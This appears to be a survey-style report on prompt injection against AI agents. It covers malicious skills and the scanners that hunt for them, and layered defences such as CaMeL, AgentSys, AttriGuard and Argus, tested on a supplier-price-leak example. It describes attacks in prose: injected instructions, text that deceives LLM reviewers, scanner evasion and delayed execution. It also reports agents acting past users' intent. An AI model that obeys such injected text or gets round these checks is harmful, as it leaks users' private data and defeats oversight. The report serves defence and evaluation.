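Rows that use different test data are hard to compare. Malicious skills made up 9% of the test set in the first two rows and 75% in the last, which alone greatly affects precision. Each team also tested its own detector.

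### Pattern rules and language-model review

Detection rates for pattern rules vary widely with the rules and the test. The 530 rules that Yang and colleagues assembled caught 90% of malicious skills written by hand for a benchmark. Ou and colleagues report that, on the 157 real skills from Liu and colleagues, Cisco's rules caught 7% and NVIDIA's caught 16%.

Yang's team uses the rules only to decide what a language model should read. If no rule matches, the skill passes, as 67% of the files did. Otherwise, the software sends the model each matching passage with up to 500 characters on either side. This reduced the false positive rate from 27.1% to 1.1%, and the model read 77% less text than it would have in the full files. Sending everything would have caught slightly more malicious skills, 80.4% instead of 76.9%, but raised more false alarms.

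Even so, at the rate Liu and colleagues found, only about 10% of this detector's alarms would be right. Its verdicts also vary from one run to the next. Three runs on the same 1,500 benign files gave 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, and the researchers suspect that the provider updated the model between runs.

Language models are worst at detecting malicious skills when the harm is entirely in the wording. In tests by Guo and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with harmful code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions. It caught 35.8% of skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers, and Cisco's language-model scanner caught 32.1%. Benign skills also tell an agent what to emphasise and how to phrase its answers, so a skill that made an assistant favour Alder would be harder to detect than one that stole passwords.

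A language-model reviewer also reads text that the attacker wrote, so a line in the skill claiming that an independent auditor has approved it might influence the verdict. Ji and colleagues note that attackers can use injected prompts to deceive both language-model guards and the agents those guards protect. A reviewer without tools can at worst give a wrong verdict, whereas the code-checking agents in the AI Now Institute's demonstration ran the malicious code. Marketplaces should therefore keep the model that judges a skill separate from any system that can run it.

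### Using attention to choose what to read

Etteib and colleagues wanted to scan whole marketplaces without having a large model read every word. They started from the idea that an injected instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each token affects the processing of the others.

The researchers' software divides a skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small model reads the whole skill with a prompt to understand how the agent should behave. The software then scores each passage $s$ by the attention its tokens receive:

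$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \bar{a}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average weight that the tokens at the end of the prompt give to token $i$ of the skill. The model calculates several sets of weights in each layer, and the average covers all the sets in the last four layers. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judges only the five highest-scoring passages.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the top five passages included the harmful one in 86% of cases, but the full detector caught only 52.4% of the skills. Most of the misses were therefore wrong verdicts by the larger model. When the same model judged every passage, it caught 47.6%, which is only one skill fewer.

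The team then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub, for an estimated $34. It cost about $76 to have the larger model read every skill in full. At these prices, human review is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of the scan.

Two researchers reviewed 359 skills flagged by one or both methods. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 27 were false alarms and 80 were security tools made for attacking other systems. They could not settle the other 121. The reported precision of 83% leaves out the disputed skills and the attack tools. If every disputed skill were harmless, precision would fall to 47%. Detectors will remain hard to evaluate while trained reviewers disagree on a third of the cases.

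The attention method found 109 of the 131 confirmed skills, and full reading found 81. The difference was greatest among the 82 skills that were disguised as something harmless, where the attention method found 68 and full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues think the larger model overlooks a harmful line when pages of ordinary documentation surround it. These figures don't measure recall, however, because a skill that both methods missed would not appear among the 131. The laboratory result suggests there may be many such skills.

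### Small models that run locally

A company may not want to send private code to an outside model provider, so Ou and colleagues built a detector around Gemma4:e4b, a compact model that a company can run on its own computers. When compact models simply read a whole skill, they rarely flagged harmless skills but missed many malicious ones.

The detector gives the model less to work out at once. Ordinary software first collects suspicious steps, with their surrounding text, from all the files. The model reads the skill's instructions to determine what the skill is for, then receives the collected steps and decides whether that purpose justifies each one. This improved the overall score, which combines precision and recall, for all five compact models on all three benchmarks.

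On the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues, the detector by Ou and colleagues missed 26%, while AI-Infra-Guard missed 13% using the same compact model. But AI-Infra-Guard wrongly flagged 16.7% of benign skills, compared with 4.8% for the other detector, and took almost five times as long. A marketplace with few reviewers might prefer the detector by Ou and colleagues, while a company checking a handful of skills could accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

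### Running the skill and watching what it does

All methods that inspect a skill before installation share a weakness. Ji and colleagues showed that an attacker can disguise a malicious skill so that it passes most of these scanners and still works as intended. They therefore built a detector that identifies malicious skills by their effects.

The detector has an agent use the skill in a sandbox. Whenever the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a marker in place of the real contents. The detector then follows the marker through the agent's text, other files and running programs, and raises an alarm if it reaches an unapproved network address. It also raises an alarm if the skill writes outside the folders it may change or installs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, the agent follows those too.

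On a benchmark that included disguised skills, the detector caught 96.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.0%. Following the markers mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, the detector caught almost as many attacks, but the false positive rate rose to 16%, because a benign skill may also open a sensitive file or use the network. The 2% is a rough estimate, based on three false alarms among only 150 benign samples. Even at 2%, there would be about 13 false alarms for each correct one in a collection like that of Liu and colleagues.

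For a more realistic test, the team used 622 of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from ClawHub, leaving out those whose effects the team could not reproduce on a single Linux computer. The detector caught an average of 87.3% across the original and disguised versions.

Most of the misses occurred because the sandboxed agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. Resisting injection protects the agent's own user, but it also hides the attack from the test because there is no harmful behavior to detect. Another agent, or the same one on another day, might follow the instruction. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent for the sandbox that follows every instruction in a skill.

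Other attacks did nothing because they needed a server that had gone offline, or an account or access key that the sandbox lacked. A few ran past the 900-second limit. That limit is 15 times the one in the study by Liu and colleagues, so more slow attacks had time to appear, but a skill could still evade any fixed limit by waiting longer, for example until the next month.

At 153 seconds each, testing all 98,380 skills would take one machine about 174 days. A marketplace that receives 500 new skills a day could test them all on one machine in about 21 hours. It would also have to test each update, and a skill that fetches its instructions from elsewhere can change without an update.

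## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Scanning skills before installation misses some malicious ones, and even well-trained models follow a small share of injected instructions. Developers therefore also try to limit the damage when a model follows one.

Suppose Alder's sales representative emails the buyer an address for confirming delivery times. The buyer asks the assistant to find the address in the message and write back that Tuesday at ten is fine. The message also contains an instruction for AI assistants to include the prices the firm pays its other suppliers. The assistant has to read the address and send the confirmation to it, but it must not send the prices.

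Private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside together make this theft possible, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Here they are the price list, Alder's message and outgoing email. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. For example, an assistant that can't open the price list can't leak it. Besides using email, an agent that can open web addresses can send data out by putting it in the address.

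The simplest protection is to give an agent at most two of the three for any one task. This doesn't prevent every harm, because an agent without access to private data can still delete files or give a slanted answer. It is also inconvenient, since an assistant that handles a firm's orders needs all three during a day.

Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that looked strong in fixed tests, so a developer can't count on the model, or on a filter, to recognise Alder's line as an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the success rate against two defences based on prompting rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate over several defences on a small Qwen model rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Better models resist more attacks, but not all of them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt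 Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

The controls below work outside the agent's model, though several use other models. They appear roughly in the order that text and actions reach them.

| Control | What it receives | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
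| Output parsing | A tool's full output | Which values the agent needs | Those values, in a fixed format |
| Isolation | A tool's full output and a list of fields to fill | What belongs in each field | The completed fields, without the original text |
| Fixed plan with data tracking | The user's request, then each planned call and the origin of its inputs | Which steps may happen, and who may receive which data | The permitted calls |
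| Causal check | A proposed tool call | Whether the agent would still make it if outside text had less influence | The call, or an empty result with a warning |
| User approval | A description of a proposed action | Whether the user wants it | The action, or a refusal |
| Process limits | Each file or network operation by the agent's programs | Whether the user's request or a standing rule allows it | The operation, or a failed command |

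### Keeping only the values the agent needs

An agent that needs an email address often receives a whole message or contact record, and the injected instruction is usually in the part it didn't need. In January 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed discarding that part. Before a tool runs, a model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits, which for an age might be 0 to 120. When the output arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits. The agent that needs an email address then receives only the address, without the injected instruction.

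This doesn't work when the user wants a summary, because the agent needs most of the text. In that case, the software first shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, a model deletes the passage that triggered the call.

The researchers tested both steps together on AgentDojo. The table gives results for the most effective of their three fixed attacks.

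| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps | Tasks completed with no attack, no defence | Tasks completed with no attack, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Almost no attacks succeeded, but Qwen failed nearly half of the tasks it had previously been able to complete. Extraction alone reduced task completion less, leaving Qwen at 63.9%, with attack success of about 1% over the three attacks. The second step sometimes misclassifies ordinary data as a trigger and deletes something the task needs.

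A false value in the right format still gets through. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, but the text the agent looks up gives an attacker's address as the doctor's. The address is well formed and the agent calls only the tools it should, so neither step blocks the payment, which goes to the attacker.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's memory

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an injected instruction gets a new chance to work at every step, because earlier tool outputs stay in the context window. In undefended runs with four tool calls, an instruction in the first output succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a later instruction has fewer remaining calls to hijack, and one in the final output has none.

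In a system called AgentSys, the main agent lists the fields it needs before it calls a tool. A temporary worker agent then reads the tool's output and fills in those fields. The worker is not given the user's request or the rest of the conversation, and ordinary software rejects any reply from it that isn't properly structured data. The main agent receives the completed fields but not the original text.

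Sometimes the worker needs other tools to fill in a field. If it tries to use one that changes something, such as a tool that sends email, another model checks the call against the user's request and the list of calls so far. This checking model doesn't see the tool outputs, so an attacker can't use them to address it directly. If the checking model refuses the call, the software removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text and lets the worker try again, up to a set number of times.

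On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.78%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks with AgentSys and 63.5% without it, but used roughly four times as many tokens with AgentSys. An automated adaptive attack succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in the banking tasks.

Isolation provided most of the protection. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with isolation alone and 8.62% of the time with only the other parts. The other parts mainly preserved usefulness, since isolation alone reduced task completion to 56.1%.

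How well isolation works depends on the type of field. An attacker can put little into a number or a date, but a summary field can hold any sentence. An injected instruction can still reach the main agent if the worker copies it into the summary.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by deciding on the steps before any model reads untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it combines an older proposal by Willison for two separate models with a way of recording where data came from. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools. For the buyer's request, the program might be:

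```
message = latest_email_from("Alder Paper")
address = extract_email_address(message)
send_email(address, "Tuesday at ten is fine.")
```

The quarantined model carries out the second line. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the address under its name, without showing it to the privileged model. Alder's line about prices can affect what the quarantined model returns as the address, but can't add a fourth line to the program. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which steps the agent may take, a property called control-flow integrity.

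A fixed plan is not enough when the task involves private data. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to answer Alder's questions using the firm's supplier notes. The plan now gives the quarantined model both Alder's message and the notes. The line in Alder's message could then get the model to write the prices into the reply, even though the assistant follows only the steps the buyer wanted.

CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. Before each call, a policy examines the tags on the inputs and allows or refuses the call. A simple policy for email is

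$$\text{allow send}(r, b) \iff r \in \text{Readers}(b)$$

where $r$ is the recipient and $b$ is the body. When software combines two values, only people who may read both can read the result:

$$\text{Readers}(x + y) = \text{Readers}(x) \cap \text{Readers}(y)$$

A reply that draws on the price list therefore keeps the price list's restrictions, however the quarantined model words it.

| Proposed email | Where the address came from | Who may read the content | Decision |
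|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery time, to the address in Alder's message | Alder | Anyone | Allow |
| The price list, to the same address | Alder | People at the buyer's firm | Refuse |
| The price list, to the firm's accountant | The firm's address book | People at the buyer's firm | Allow |

Somebody has to write the policy, and can easily make it too strict or too loose. Requiring recipients to come from the address book would block the first email, which the buyer asked for. If the policy checked only who is allowed to read a message, Alder could redirect a harmless one to a stranger.

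### What a fixed plan costs

In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it reduced the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without an attack from 57.6% to 38.0%. Wen and colleagues measured a drop in task completion from 63.5% to 30.0% for GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was also slow, averaging 165 seconds per task on Gemini, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent.

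The tasks are lost mainly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It needs the format of a tool's output in advance, and it can't handle a request such as "do what the attached checklist says", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

More capable models plan better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent divides the work among specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

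In the security test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the strongest models also gained the least from CaMeL. The test used a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Without a defense, fixed attacks succeeded in 36.1% of trials against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On those figures alone, a company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks and be no more secure. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so an attacker can't add a step to the agent's plan by rewriting the injected text.

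Their main finding is that the guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. An agent that reads mail may return part of Alder's message to a coordinating agent, which includes it in a request to a third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model reads Alder's text and plans accordingly. The group therefore breaks CaMeL's rules even though each agent follows them. With CaMeL on every agent, attacks still succeeded in 0.5% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, always in this way.

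The fix is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have software refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average. The tests of CaMeL used no data policies, because the results would have depended on which policies the researchers chose. They therefore measure how well CaMeL prevents added steps, but not how well it keeps data such as a price list private.

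### Relaxing or extending the plan

FIDES also tracks data, but it doesn't need the whole plan at the start. According to *SPA* (2026), it keeps two labels for everything in the planning model's context so far. The confidentiality label records how sensitive the information is, and the integrity label records how far it can be trusted. FIDES checks each new call against both. If someone has written the rules for it, FIDES can refuse to send email outside the firm once the context includes the price list and Alder's message, while still allowing a calendar search.

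CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. For instance, a firm could require the buyer's approval before any payment on every path through the program. If the check finds a path without approval, the privileged model gets a description of the fault and tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

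Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. A misleading page could still make the model that reads the screen choose the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website.

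Tracking also fails wherever data leaves the tracked system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches", which is rarely everywhere. If the assistant saves the price list as a file and another program later reads it, the new copy may have no tags.

### Asking whether outside text caused the call

A causal check leaves the ordinary agent loop in place and examines each tool call just before it happens. He and colleagues built one, AttriGuard, around the question of whether the agent would make the same call if outside text still supplied facts but had less power to give orders. They define the control effect of that text on a call $c$ as

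$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call given the text as it arrived, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when the text can only inform. Suppose the agent would confirm Tuesday at ten with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The effect is about 0.05, so the buyer's request explains the call. If the probability of sending the price list falls from 0.40 to 0.01, the effect is about 3.7, and Alder's line explains it.

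Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a rougher test:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A model rewrites the outside text as neutral statements, keeping its facts. "Send the report" might become "The text says that someone should send the report."
3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the same call appears, the software runs the original. If only the inputs differ, a second model judges whether the call still serves the user's task. If the call is missing, the software blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

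No fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. With the defence, Llama 3.3 completed 54.4% of tasks, down from 59.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67.4%, up from 57.6%. AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent, far less than CaMeL took.

AttriGuard offers no guarantee, however, because the agent still reads the attacker's text. An automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per task succeeded on 4 of 61 tasks with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. The rival defences in the same test failed on 25 to 82% of tasks, so AttriGuard clearly did better, though its exact failure rate is uncertain. Its rewriting preserves facts, so a false address presented as a fact would probably survive.

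An injected instruction can also take effect several steps after the agent reads it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares repeated runs over several steps to catch a gradual shift. When the software finds one, it cleans the suspect text and lets the agent carry on. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, the researchers recorded no successful attacks, and agents completed an average of 76.1% of tasks under attack. The software raised false alarms in 2 to 5% of harmless cases.

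### Asking the user

Many products ask the user for approval before an agent does something risky. The user knows what they wanted, and no automatic check has that information. But people often approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group saw prompts for 238 actions that went beyond the task and approved 96 of them (40.3%).

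Another group wrote permission rules, and its members approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached a prompt. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the rules decided which actions reached a prompt. But among the first 94 participants analysed, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the human-in-the-loop group.

The frequency of approval prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

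Software practitioners describe similar pressures in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The paper warns that users may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue.

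An approval prompt for one action can also hide the combined effect of a series of actions. Opening the price list and replying to Alder each look normal on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links the latest request to earlier steps and shows their combined effect. Data tags could supply this information, so that instead of "Send an email?" the software asks "Send your suppliers' prices to an address from Alder's message?", which makes the problem obvious. If the software asks only when a policy would otherwise refuse, the buyer also sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read them.

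### Limits on the agent's programs

A local agent's programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server, whatever the agent decides. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a defence built at this level in November 2026. Argus runs on Linux and works with existing agents without changes to their code.

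Argus derives a list of permissions from the user's request. A request to edit a file gives permission to read and change that file, but not to delete it. Standing rules cover things users rarely mention, such as which server supplies software packages. Argus pauses risky operations until it has checked them, and a separate model judges any that the request and the rules don't settle. Argus also tracks sensitive data. If a program reads a password file, for example, Argus marks that program and any other that receives data from it, then applies stricter checks to where they can send data.

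When Argus refuses an operation, it stops the program responsible and lets the agent continue. After ten such interventions, it ends the session. The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks with agents that ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alarm |
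|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus lowered the task completion rate by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It worked well against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole passwords, so it is a useful second barrier when a scanner misses a malicious skill. It did much worse when the attack used the same operations as the real task, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. In the buyer's case, both emails to Alder might go through the same mail service, so Argus would have little to distinguish them unless the firm had marked the price list as sensitive.

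The researchers also ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1 in this test. CaMeL prevented 54.8% of attacks, compared with 61.1% for Argus, and the agent completed 77.0% of tasks. CaMeL did much better in other teams' tests, where almost no attacks succeeded. One likely reason for the difference is that these agents work through a command line, a single tool that can do almost anything, so a plan that permits its use restricts very little. One group of attacks also placed the instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design.

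### Why developers combine defences

Google argued for layered defences in June 2025, when it described how it protects Gemini. It combined model training with filters on incoming content, removal of suspicious links and user confirmation, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them. Anthropic also adds safeguards around Claude Fable 5.1 instead of relying only on the model's training.

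The benefit depends on how the layers fail. If $A$ is the event that the model follows an injected instruction and $B$ is the event that a later check misses the resulting call, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

If the model follows 2% of injected instructions and the check misses 10% of the resulting calls, 0.2% of attacks succeed. But an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. If every text that gets past the model also gets past the check, $P(B \mid A)$ is 1 and the check adds no protection.

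Developers should therefore combine defenses with different weaknesses. Output parsing and a causal check can both pass a false address, so using them together helps little against that attack. A data policy stops some of these attacks because it blocks sending the price list to any address outside the firm, true or false.

Layers of defence written in ordinary code are especially useful because they don't follow instructions in the text they check. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter in application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The filter's task was comparatively easy if the developer could specify exactly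 which secrets to look for.

Commercial protection layers are still imperfect. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports attacks on Gemini Flash 3.6 through Google's public service, with all the service's protections in place. The attacks produced a working injection for 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 25 queries for each.

### A safe action can still carry a false answer

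Suppose the buyer asks only for a summary of Alder's message, which falsely says that an independent test found Alder's delivery the fastest in the region. Under CaMeL, the plan is to fetch the message, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The false claim reaches the buyer because the buyer asked to see a summary. CaMeL prevents the claim from triggering another tool call, but the buyer may still place an order because of it.

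The developers of these controls mostly acknowledge the limit. He and colleagues leave out text-only attacks, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude wrong content that an agent writes into a file it was supposed to edit. Protecting answers requires some check on whether they are true.

Source labels are the easiest addition. A system that tracks where values came from can display "according to Alder's email" beside the claim about the test. Software should attach the label, because a model that reads the attacker's text may get the source wrong. Showing the buyer whose claim it is may not be enough, since "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what people chose in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. That evidence is only indirect, because those labels disclosed a commercial interest rather than the source of a fact.

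Comparing sources is a stronger check if the sources are independent. If three unconnected sources are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If Alder wrote all three, the chance is still 10%. This fits the earlier experiments, where searching again helped against Korn's single planted passage, but extra planted pages strengthened the attack by Chen and colleagues. An assistant that only counts pages can therefore make the problem worse. It needs to consider who controls each page and whether one page got its information from another, which is hard to establish for unfamiliar websites.

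A citation check compares a statement in the answer with the page it cites. It can catch an assistant that reports one-day delivery when Alder's terms specify four days, but it can't catch a false statement that the page contains or a good source that the answer left out. Every link in Chen and colleagues' chain of planted citations would pass a check limited to whether the cited page supports the statement.

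To check the claim about Alder's delivery, the assistant would have to follow the citations back to the independent test. If it finds no test, it should tell the buyer that Alder is the only source for the claim.
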